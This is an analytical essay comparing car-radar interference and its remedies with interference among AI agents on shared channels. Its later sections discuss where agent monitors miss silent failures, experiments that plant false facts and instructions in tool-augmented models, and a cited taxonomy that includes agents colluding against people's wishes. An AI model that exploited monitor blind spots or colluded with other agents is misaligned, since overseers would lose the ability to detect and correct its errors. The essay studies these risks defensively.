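Common rules and random timing reduce interference but don't eliminate it, so a receiver also needs to detect when its input is worse than usual. This is hard because the most common kind of damage is noise that hides the cars ahead. The radar's list of objects is then short or empty, just as it would be on an empty road.

### Why an empty list can mean two things

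A radar counts a peak as an object if its power exceeds a threshold. Noise fluctuates, so it sometimes exceeds the threshold too. In the standard model, this happens in any one cell with probability

e^(−T/m)

where T is the threshold and m is the average noise power. Buller and colleagues write that a car radar should have no more than about one false alarm per million samples, which requires a threshold of 13.8 times the average noise. An echo that fluctuates around an average power s exceeds the threshold with probability

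e^(−T/(m + s))

For an echo 100 times as strong as the noise, that is 87%.

Now suppose interference makes the noise ten times as strong. If the threshold stays the same, the radar still detects the object, but noise alone exceeds the threshold in a quarter of all cells. A radar with 200 distance cells would report about 50 false objects per sweep.

A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector prevents this by raising the threshold along with the noise. Its common form sets the threshold by averaging the power in the cells around the one it is testing and multiplying the average by a fixed factor. It skips the immediate neighbours because an object's own echo may spill into them.

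| | Normal noise | Tenfold noise, fixed threshold | Tenfold noise, CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per cell | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of detecting the object | 87% | 88% | 28% |

CFAR thus keeps false alarms rare by missing real objects, and an empty list is then much weaker evidence that nothing is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car is at the distance in question. An empty list lowers that chance to 1.4% under normal noise but only to 7.4% under tenfold noise, and the list looks the same in both cases.

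In 2012, MOSARIM, a European research project on radar interference, ranked CFAR, which adjusts the detection threshold to the noise level, first among its remedies. Buller and colleagues removed it from their own list because it makes the radar less sensitive. A fixed threshold at least makes interference obvious. In the chamber test by Longman and colleagues, the fixed-threshold radar showed false objects in a line straight ahead and a curve, a pattern that doesn't look much like traffic.

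The CFAR radar has to measure the noise to set its threshold. If it passed that measurement on with its list of objects, the car could distinguish an empty road from a noisy receiver. Each type of radar would need its own baseline, though. In the same chamber, 30 interferers raised one radar's noise by 8 dB but lowered another's signal-to-noise ratio by only about 4 dB. Noise can also rise for other reasons, such as reflections from the road surface.

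### Finding and repairing spoiled samples

A radar can look for interference earlier, in the raw signal. Interfering chirps with a different slope produce bursts that are usually stronger than the echoes, so the simplest method is to look for samples with unusually high amplitude. But the bursts vary so much in form that *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* describes a robust detector as hard to design.

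*CFAR-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Automotive Radar Systems* (2021) uses the CFAR detector to find interference. The method divides each chirp into short pieces and calculates a spectrum for each. An echo keeps the same frequency from piece to piece, while the interfering chirp sweeps across frequencies and stands out only briefly at each one. The detector marks the samples where this happens, and the radar either sets them to zero or keeps their phase and replaces their amplitude with the average of the clean samples at the same frequency.

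Setting samples to zero also deletes the echoes in them, and the radar has to discard more samples when the interferer's chirp closely resembles its own. In the earlier example, the victim's frequency climbed by 26 MHz per microsecond and the interferer's by 10, so the burst covered about 8% of the chirp. If the interferer's frequency climbed by 24 MHz per microsecond instead, the burst would last 12.5 of the chirp's 19 microseconds. Even if the radar identified every spoiled sample correctly, it would keep only a third of its signal-to-noise ratio, which would shorten its range by about a quarter.

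The fractional Fourier transform avoids much of this loss. It concentrates a chirp of a given slope into a narrow peak, which the radar can remove while keeping most of the echo, however long the burst lasted.

Other methods estimate the samples lost to interference. *Matrix-Pencil Approach-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radar Systems* (2021) treats the echoes from a scene as the sum of a few steady waves. The radar uses the clean samples to find the frequencies and strengths of those waves, then calculates the missing samples from them. *RadarCom* (2026) compares successive chirps. A real echo changes smoothly from one chirp to the next, so a sudden jump in power suggests interference, and the radar replaces the affected sample by interpolation. The interference in that study came from radars that also send data by varying the starting frequency of their chirps. Before repair, it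 caused an average of 11.43 false detections per frame.

Buller and colleagues expect such repairs to yield 3 to 20 dB. By the fourth-power law, that would let continuous tracking in their collision-warning simulation begin at 25 to 66 metres instead of 21. One variant uses a database of other radars' signals to recognise their pulses. It fails if the database is incomplete, and it may not protect against a radar with similar settings.

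A repaired frame can look as clean as an undamaged one even though some of its samples are predictions. A radar should record how many samples it has replaced so the car can give the frame less weight.

### Error rates of a learned detector

Engineers have also trained neural networks to find interference. *FMCW Radar2Radar Interference Detection with a Recurrent Neural Network* describes a network that marks spoiled samples as they arrive and is small enough to run on a car radar's own processor. Its test used simulated signals.

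*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports error rates for a related task, detecting radar in a band shared with mobile phones. The detector was right 88% of the time. When it reported a radar, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed 21% of the radar signals. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 75%, when strong phone signals interfered with a weak radar signal.

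The 94% also depends on how common radar was in the test. The three overall figures imply that nearly half of the test examples contained radar, and that the detector raised a false alarm on about 4% of the others. If only 5% of examples had contained radar, about half of its alarms would have been false.

### Listening during the pause

Pause sensing, in which a radar listens between frames, measures interference without the radar's own echoes. The very low threshold that worked well in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* was a total power of 0.1 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). But the simulated measurement includes only the interferers' power and omits the receiver's own noise, which is about 13 picowatts in the same model, more than 100 times the threshold. A real radar would need a higher threshold, and higher thresholds worked less well in the simulation, so pause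 sensing probably helps less than the simulation suggests.

The measurement also covers only the pause. The other trigger for changing frequency is a count of spoiled chirps during the frame, which shows how the observation itself was affected.

### Testing a suspected ghost

A ghost target is a single clear peak, so it may pass all of these checks. The victim radar can test it by changing its own signal. If it starts its next chirps 0.2 microseconds later than planned, the echo from a real car also returns 0.2 microseconds later, so the measured distance stays the same. The other radar's chirp still arrives at its original time, which is now 0.2 microseconds closer to the start of the victim's chirp, so the ghost appears 30 metres closer.

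Changing the slope also works. According to *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019), even a slight difference in slope spreads a ghost's energy over many distances and speeds, and a larger difference spreads it further. The false object fades, but the noise floor rises, which can hide real objects.

A radar can sometimes detect ghosts without changing its own signal. *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller* (2019) points out that the clocks of two radars drift relative to each other, so a ghost moves and smears during a frame. A clock difference of ten parts per million adds up to 0.13 microseconds over a 12.8-millisecond frame, which moves the ghost by about 19 metres. Drift of this size would make sharp ghosts rarer than in models with perfectly matched radars. Random frequency hopping by other cars also helps, because the ghosts they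 cause then appear in only some chirps.

### Standard remedies as more cars carry radar

Repairing a signal requires enough clean samples, and crowding leaves fewer of them. In their May 2026 evaluation, Longman and colleagues simulated four conventional methods of avoiding interference, all from the MOSARIM project. The researchers raised the share of cars with radar and recorded how often the victim radar detected its target.

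| Remedy | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Random delays between chirps | Almost none |
| Polarization set by the radar's position on the car | Moderate improvement |
| Frequency band set by the radar's position on the car | Larger improvement, but weak for side radars in dense traffic when each car had seven radars |
| Synchronised slots in time and frequency | Detection stayed high even when most cars had radar |

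Random delays made little difference partly because the simulated radars already had randomly chosen settings, so few pairs would have interfered with each other repeatedly. Delays might help more among identical radars. The only remedy that still worked in the densest conditions requires the radars to synchronise, for example by satellite. None of the four remedies repairs spoiled samples, so how well repair would work at these densities is still an open question.

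### AI agents that behave normally and fail

AI agents have no noise floor to measure. Most monitoring software instead tracks their behaviour, such as tool failures, how often agents retry and how much computation they use. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) tested how much such behaviour reveals about bad input.

The researchers used 32 tasks from GAIA, a test set for AI assistants. Each task had an attached file, such as a spreadsheet, image or recording. A coordinator passed the work between specialised agents. They ran each task with clean data and again with altered data, for example with two table columns swapped or an image blurred. They collected 614 pairs of runs with three models.

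To compare two runs, they reduced each to a list of steps that recorded which agent acted, which tool it used and whether the tool worked, but not what the agents wrote. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list. A run that grew from three steps to nine would score at least 6/9, or 0.67. Repeated runs on clean data differed by only 0.05 on average.

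| | Same result as the clean run | Different result |
|---|---|---|
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The agents changed course in 80% of the runs with altered data, so a change of course is a fairly good sign of a problem with the input. But it is a poor sign of a wrong answer, because the agents changed course more often in runs that ended with the same result (90%) than in those that ended with a different one (72%). If a monitor stopped every run in which an agent changed course, about half of the runs it stopped would have ended with the same result, and it would still miss more than a quarter of the changed results.

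In one spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the number cells made the agents repeat calculations and check facts, so they took nine steps instead of three to reach the same result. In an image task, a watermark did not change the agents' steps, but they left some fractions out of their answer. Like a radar under CFAR, the agents returned a shorter list with no sign of a problem.

Monitoring how much computation agents use would not catch the silent failures, which used about as much as clean runs. The runs that recovered used a median of 1.5 times as much as clean runs, so a strict limit would stop some agents that were successfully working around bad data.

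Agents counted as "recovered" if they reached the same result as with clean data, even if that result was wrong. The comparison also requires a clean run, which an agent at work does not have. Because the researchers altered the data themselves, their percentages measure how agents react to degraded input, not how often other agents cause it.

### Checking the content

A monitor can also check what the agents read. Mazhar and colleagues give the example of a misread table header that leads an agent to calculate growth larger than the company's total revenue. A simple rule about plausible values would have rejected the table before any other agent used it. Rules like this miss plausible errors, such as a waiting time of 12 minutes instead of 21.

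Some interference leaves even the content looking correct. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, describes two agents that share a tool for formatting dates. One agent sets the tool to put the year first. The other later uses it, expecting the month first, and gets its analysis wrong. Neither agent meant any harm, and an ordinary log records only that the tool worked.

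In experiments, Wang planted false facts, preferences and instructions. A keyword detector often wrongly flagged corrections as contamination, because an answer such as "not Lyon, but Paris" still contains the word Lyon. On factual cases, its false-positive rate was 83%, measured against another AI model's judgement.

Asking a model to check itself within the same conversation was unreliable. Depending on the model, it reduced contamination by up to 45% or increased it by 14%. Checking in a separate conversation, without the contaminated material, was more useful. It reduced contamination by 20 to 79%, with a median of 36.5%, so nearly two-thirds remained in the median case.

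### Detectors of AI-written text and records of origin

An agent could also run web pages through a detector of AI-written text. The detector's error rates depend on the length of the text, the model that wrote it and any later editing, so a rate from one test may not hold elsewhere. The proportion of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI-written text is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On a forum where 2% of posts are AI-written, about a third of its flags would be wrong. If 40% of posts were AI-written, less than 2% of its flags would be wrong.

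A detector of AI-written text is more useful for estimating how much of a channel comes from AI models than for deciding which page to believe. In the search experiment by Yu and colleagues, even with a perfect detector, an agent that discarded every ordinary AI-written article would have been left with a less accurate collection.

Provenance records, which show where information came from and what has happened to it since, are more informative. Mazhar and colleagues logged which earlier results each new result depended on, so they could trace everything that an altered table had affected. A company can do this for its own team of agents mostly by keeping good records. On the open web, most pages have no such record, and anyone who copies a text can omit its record. A cryptographic signature can prove who published a status report and when, but the report may still be wrong.

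Without records, an agent can look for signs of copying, and shared mistakes are the best clue. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sources would give the same wrong answer once in 1,000 cases. If one source copies the other, they would do so once in ten cases, 100 times as often. A shared correct answer is almost no evidence of copying, because it occurs in 81% of cases without copying and 90% with it.

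This test is much weaker for AI agents, because similar models make the same errors without copying. The figures reported for language models are roughly an error correlation of 0.39 and the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both models err. At those rates, a shared mistake is only about four times as likely with copying as without it. The agent may not need to know whether copying or similarity explains the shared mistake, since the second source adds little in both cases.

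### When one report counts twice

Copying does the most harm when a report comes back to an agent by several routes and the agent mistakes it for independent confirmation. Engineers who combine data from several sensors call this double counting.

Suppose agent A measures the waiting time at a server as 20 minutes, with a standard error of 4 minutes. Agents B and C read A's post, and each writes its own summary. Agent D reads both summaries and treats them as independent. The rule for combining independent estimates with variances v₁ and v₂ is

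1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

Each summary has a variance of 4² = 16, so D calculates a variance of 8, or a standard error of 2.8 minutes. D posts this result, and A combines it with its own measurement. The variance falls to 5.3 and the standard error to 2.3 minutes, as if three agents had measured the wait, although only A did.

If the real wait is 28 minutes, A's original measurement was off by two standard errors, which is unusual but possible. After the round trip, the error looks like 3.5 standard errors. A might now reject a correct report of 28 minutes as an obvious mistake.

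Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates when nobody knows how much they have in common. For a single quantity, it replaces the rule above with

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one, so the method never counts the same information twice. With two variances of 16, the result is 16 whatever the weight, and D's standard error stays at 4 minutes.

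For one quantity, the best choice of w selects the more precise estimate. The method is more useful when reports cover several quantities. Suppose one report gives the wait at server A with a variance of 1 and the wait at server B with a variance of 9, and another report has these the other way round. With w = ½, the combined variance is 1.8 for each server, whereas either report alone would leave one server with a variance of 9. If the reports were independent, the ordinary rule would give 0.9, half the variance this method gives.

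Covariance intersection prevents false confidence but does not correct a false report. It also requires an honest error estimate from each source, and most web pages and messages don't include one. Agents that keep provenance records can give each original measurement an identifier and count it only once, but every agent that summarises the measurement has to pass the identifier on.

### What to do with a degraded input

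The mildest response is to keep the observation but trust it less. A radar can use its noise level to calculate how much less. If it can normally confirm that the lane is clear for 200 metres, then after a 10 dB rise in noise it should confirm only the first 112 metres, and the car can slow down accordingly. An AI agent can give a wider range when it estimates a waiting time, or treat a search that found nothing as weak evidence that nothing exists.

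Switching to another channel helps if the activity that degrades the first does not also degrade the second. In the interviews by Buller and colleagues, car and radar companies mentioned shifting a function to a different sensor. A camera does not pick up radar signals, so it makes a good substitute in daylight and clear weather. For an agent, a second search engine that indexes the same pages offers much less protection. Switching can also crowd the alternative, as when all ten refused agents in the server experiment moved to the smaller server together. Agents that detect the same problem at the same moment should not all choose the same alternative.

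The companies' other options included disabling the feature and notifying the driver. This was reasonable for the systems of 2017, in which the driver had to be ready to take over. A car without a driver needs a safe way to continue or stop by itself. Whether an AI agent should continue or stop depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. An agent comparing restaurants can continue and mention its doubts, while one about to make a payment or delete files should stop and ask its user. If the channel may be overloaded, stopping is also better than retrying immediately, because every retry adds to the load.

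## Does the argument from radar to AI agents hold?

The case for expecting AI agents to have the same trouble as car radars rests on five premises:

1. Agents observe the world through channels on which other agents leave traces.
2. Those traces are large compared with the information that an agent is looking for.
3. Similar agents leave traces that can pass for real information.
4. The number of agents grows faster than the capacity of the channels.
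5. No single agent gains enough from restraint to hold back by itself.

If all five premises are true, agents observe less well as their numbers grow, unless someone intervenes. The premise that agents resemble one another matters least, because traces that nobody mistakes for information can still crowd out what a reader wants, as raised noise does in radar. But the conclusion does not follow if capacity keeps pace with the number of agents. Physics and a limited band make most of the premises true for car radar, whereas for AI agents each premise depends on how people build and run the channel.

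### Do agents really share channels?

AI agents can often avoid one another, while radars that use the same band on the same road hardly can. A coding agent may spend hours in one user's files, and an agent that does a company's accounts may read only that company's database, which strangers' agents do not write to. Even on a public forum, an agent reads only a few of the posts.

The premise does hold for agents that search the web, follow a status page or wait in a queue. Traces are already common there. By Druck and Smith's count, more than 40% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were at least partly AI-written. An agent doing private work is also less isolated than it looks if it downloads public code or looks up an error message.

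### Text does not add up like radio power

A radar receives all signals added together, so another car's signal can swamp the echo. Web pages stay separate, so a reader can rank them, discard the irrelevant ones and check whether the rest make sense. This is probably the most important difference between the two channels.

Ranking has limits, though. Suppose an agent reads the top ten search results and only one page on the web answers its question. Suppose also that each irrelevant page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking above the useful one, independently of the others.

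| Irrelevant pages | Average number ranked above the useful page | Chance that the useful page is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The agent has almost no trouble with up to about 5,000 pages, but at about 20,000 the search is nearly useless. A search engine that made half as many ranking errors could handle twice as many pages, so ranking keeps working as long as its error rate falls as fast as the number of irrelevant pages grows. On the real web the drop would be less sudden, because pages written by the same model tend to rank high or low together.

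The table also counts all other pages as useless. But agents can learn from one another's posts, unlike ordinary radars, which learn nothing from one another's chirps. Most of the ordinary AI-written articles in the search experiment by Yu and colleagues were correct.

A post can be useful even when it looks like noise. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work out a hidden coin toss from two clues. One clue was the result of a second, unrelated toss, and the other showed whether the two tosses matched. Each clue alone tells the agent nothing about the hidden toss, but together they give the answer. Agents that saw both obtained 90% of the available information.

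The size of the traces is a weak point in the argument when the traces are text. The argument is stronger on this point for requests to a server, which do add up, because even a refused request takes some work to handle.

Text is worse than radio in one respect, which is that it lasts. When a radar stops transmitting, its interference is gone by the next frame, but a misleading page stays up until someone removes it. If N agents each post r pages a day and a page lasts L days on average, the number of pages settles at

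N × r × L

If all agents post at the same rate, ten agents whose pages last a year keep as many pages online as 3,650 agents whose pages last a day. The number of agents active today can therefore be a poor measure of how many pages current and past agents have left online.

### When a false trace passes for a real one

An AI agent may be able to recognize a false statement because it contradicts something the agent already knows or comes from a source with a poor record. A radar can't check whether a ghost target makes sense, because the target has no content. Much of the information that agents accept is also true. If one agent correctly reports a queue, the next agent is right to believe it.

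But an agent is a poor judge of errors that it would have made itself. The nine models that Kohli tested counted as only about two independent judges, so checking a post against an agent's own knowledge or other agents' answers is a weaker test than it seems. Measuring directly is better. An agent that reads that a server is down can send it one request, much as a radar can shift its timing to see whether a suspected ghost moves. But if a thousand agents do this, their requests may overload the server.

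Even for radar, it is still uncertain how much extra harm similarity causes. Buller and colleagues, who had treated all interference as noise, suggested testing radars against two groups of transmitters, one with identical waveforms and one emitting white noise. Researchers could run a similar test on AI agents by having an agent answer questions after reading posts by copies of itself, and again after reading the same number of posts by other models. If the posts were equally accurate, any extra errors in the first case would be due to similarity.

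### Capacity that money can buy

The supply of radio spectrum is fixed, whereas a company can rent more servers. If the number of agents and the number of sites they visit both grow tenfold, the load on each server stays the same.

The radar band is less fixed than this contrast suggests, since US regulators made it five times as wide in 2017. But Buller and colleagues report that the same decision moved car radars out of an older band at 24 GHz and opened the wider band to airport radars, including those that detect debris on runways. The new capacity therefore came with new users, and faster websites may likewise attract more agents.

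Agents can also pay to read more. In the search example with 10,000 irrelevant pages, an agent that reads 20 results instead of 10 raises its chance of finding the useful page from 46% to 99.7%, at roughly twice the cost. People, such as the volunteers who checked curl's bug reports, can't increase their reading so easily. The number of agents is therefore most likely to outgrow the capacity to read their output where people have to do the reading.

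### Who gains from restraint?

Suppose that an operator would lose 10 units of benefit by holding its agents back, and that all users of the channel together would gain 100. An operator that runs 30% of the agents would get about 30 of that gain, so it would benefit from holding back. One that runs 1% would get only 1, so it would have no reason to. A single driver is always in the second operator's position. One owner can run many AI agents, but the average Moltbook owner's 88 agents were still a tiny share of the total.

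Competition makes restraint even less attractive. In another part of Qian's study, agents bet against one another on hidden facts, and those who bet correctly split the pool. The difference between two agents' wealth growth rates closely matched the difference in how much information they had. By that rule, interference that reduced every agent's information by the same amount would not change their relative positions, so no agent would get ahead by protecting the shared channel.

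Each agent would still gain by protecting its own observations. In one of Qian's markets, three agents observed the same fact with error rates of 0, 10 and 25%. After 40 rounds, the agent with no errors held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. This was an extreme market, in which agents could bet everything on one outcome and lose it permanently.

Website owners can change these incentives by charging for each request or refusing it, which nobody does for car radar. A fee equal to the harm a request causes others would give even the smallest operator a reason to send fewer requests. However, owners mainly know and care about their own costs. Someone who pays for servers has good reason to limit traffic, but a forum that earns money from activity has less reason to refuse posts that mislead its readers. An owner who removes a false page also can't remove the copies on other sites.

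Regulators do restrict some radars near roads. The ECC proposed that roadside radars leave car radars undisturbed for at least 240 of every 250 milliseconds. Such a limit is much easier to enforce on a few fixed installations than on millions of moving cars. Popular websites are also fixed points that many agents have to pass through, so rules are more likely to work there than on the road.

### Sixteen years of warnings about car radar

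If the premises hold best for radar, its history is a useful test of forecasts like this one. The European project MOSARIM ran from January 2010 to December 2012. Its description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, warned that it would be "too late" to look for remedies once interference was already disabling safety radars. It also predicted serious consequences for radar development after 2015 without the research. The text comes from a funding proposal, so its writers had a reason to stress the danger. On its page about the project, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which took part, also predicted that the number of radars and the risk of interference would rise sharply within a few years.

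In October 2016 Tom Wilson, a manager at the chipmaker NXP, told a conference that the company saw no problem yet, "but we know it will be". Buller and colleagues quoted him in their 2018 study, which also warned about lost tracking distance. The forecast was much the same nearly ten years later, in March 2026, when Bazzi and colleagues, one of whom works at NXP, described the problem as "not critical today" but expected by the industry to grow.

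The number of radars did increase in that time. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. Longman and colleagues note that the United States, the European Union and Japan have since made it compulsory. But older cars stay on the road for many years, and some braking systems may use cameras instead of radar, so the share of all cars with radar rises more slowly than you might expect from these rules.

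The 2018 warning was also conditional. In a conference paper on the same work, Buller expected serious degradation in a radar "without interference mitigation strategies". In slides for NHTSA, the team added that existing remedies could preserve good performance, although some would need agreement across the industry. Several of the nine companies the team interviewed in 2017 were already using remedies such as discarding spoiled pulses.

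Those remedies may explain an apparent contradiction in Longman and colleagues' work. They attribute today's manageable interference to the small share of cars with radar, yet conclude that without effective mitigation, radars could fall short of requirements even when that share is fairly low. Both statements can be true if radars on the market already suppress much of the interference. In that case, the early warnings may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted. They may also have exaggerated it. It is hard to tell, because none of them included both a date and a level of failure.

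Evidence from ordinary driving is scarce. An April 2021 project report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, said that interference already affected car radars "to some extent", but that drivers were unlikely to notice because manufacturers kept improving the radars. Longman and colleagues cite no accident caused by interference, although one would have strengthened their case.

A lack of known accidents is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose that interference blinds a radar 1% of the time and that a car needs emergency braking once in ten years. The two would coincide once in 1,000 years of driving. Among a million such cars, this would happen about 1,000 times a year, but in many cases the driver or a camera would prevent a crash. Investigators would have trouble tracing the remaining crashes to interference, because the interfering car would be gone and the radar would have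 recorded nothing unusual. One confirmed accident would prove that interference can cause a crash, but not that crashes increase with the number of radars.

For AI agents, this history is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume nobody will adapt. But carmakers had years of research to draw on and a strong interest in avoiding crashes, so their example gives little reason to expect that adaptation will happen by itself.

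### Twenty agents, sixteen positions

Radar engineers can extrapolate because noise grows fairly steadily with the number of interferers. This may not work for AI agents. In July 2026 Qian published an experiment with small groups of 20 agents. Qian had publicly fixed the predictions and pass marks before the runs began. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions along a line. A reward was highest at position 12, and a competing bonus was available only at position 0, where the experimenter wanted the agents to go. The agents also earned a little more by standing together.

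A common type of theory predicts that the agents will spread out and that their average position will shift gradually as the incentives change. Qian tested nine combinations of reward and bonus, with eight groups each, and none of the 72 groups spread out as predicted. When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all 20 agents chose position 0 in every measured round. When the bonus was smaller, they usually gathered at or near position 12.

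Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Under identical conditions, with a bonus of 6 and a highest reward of 8.4, seven groups settled near position 12 and one settled almost entirely at position 0.

Qian then raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, which had no clear effect. When Qian instead cut the highest reward from 8.4 to 2.4, all eight groups moved to position 0. Qian suggests that interventions on such groups either tip them into another state or do nothing, but labels this reading exploratory. The comparison was uneven because the bonus rose by 8% while the reward fell by 71%. The bonus would have needed to rise by more than 40% to exceed the original highest reward.

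The jump is unsurprising, because agents that can all see which position is rewarded more will all switch at the same point. In two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, Qian's agents hardly responded to the incentives. The main experiment also used 20 agents throughout, so it does not show what happens as a group grows.

Extrapolating from a few group sizes is riskier for agents than for radars. Noise measurements with 5 and 15 radars give a reasonable idea of what 30 will do. Tests with 5 and 15 agents could both look harmless even though a group of 30 can shift abruptly into a different pattern, and a single test at 30 might miss that shift. Researchers who want to know how interference grows among agents will need to test many group sizes, with repeated runs at each.

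### Among the other risks from many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people don't want them to.

Mutual interference doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. The nine agents that left a server idle failed to coordinate. Radio users who profit by spreading into a neighbour's half of the band are in conflict. But radars on fixed frequencies spoil one another's measurements without responding to one another, and an agent that posts an honest mistake may never learn who read it. In such cases, changing the channel, such as by widening the band or making old posts expire, may achieve more than changing the agents' incentives.

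Hammond and colleagues also list conditions that make failures more likely. Two of them are closer to interference: network effects, where errors spread from agent to agent, and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. Qian cites their report when warning that research on many-agent risks often assumes smooth responses to incentives and oversight. The warning is only partly fair to Hammond and colleagues, who also discuss abrupt shifts. It applies more directly to anyone who uses the radar formulas to predict how AI agents will behave.

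### If half the agents left

In a hypothetical forum, 1,000 agents look up and report how well various online services are working. Each agent unintentionally posts one misleading page a day, and the forum now holds 100,000 such pages. One night, a random half of the agents leave for good, so the mix of models stays the same. The remaining agents behave as before.

In the radar model, only active transmitters cause interference, so switching off half of them halves the interference at once. A radar limited by interference would see 19% farther in its next frame, because range grows by a factor of the fourth root of 2. If the forum worked like this, the remaining agents would make fewer mistakes the next morning.

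If pages persist, the outcome depends on who removes them. Suppose first that misleading pages expire after 100 days on average, at a steady rate. After t days, the share that remains of the original number is

½ + ½e^(−t/100)

If nobody removes misleading pages, their number keeps rising, but by 500 a day instead of 1,000. A third possibility is that the agents themselves delete misleading pages. When half the agents leave, posting and deletion both slow by half, so the number of misleading pages does not change.

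| What determines the amount of misleading material | One day later | 100 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agents now active, as in radar | 50% | 50% |
| Pages expire by themselves | 99.5% | 68% |
| Nobody removes pages | 100.5% | 150% |
| Agents remove one another's pages | 100% | 100% |

If agents clean up misleading material in proportion to their numbers, doubling the number of agents would not increase the amount of it in the long run.

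The forum's server would recover faster than its pages. If it can handle 100 requests per second and was receiving 90, the departure cuts that to 45, and by the queue formula the average response time falls from 100 milliseconds to 18. The remaining agents would notice the faster server within seconds, but if pages expire as in the second row, the forum would still hold 93% of its misleading pages two weeks later.
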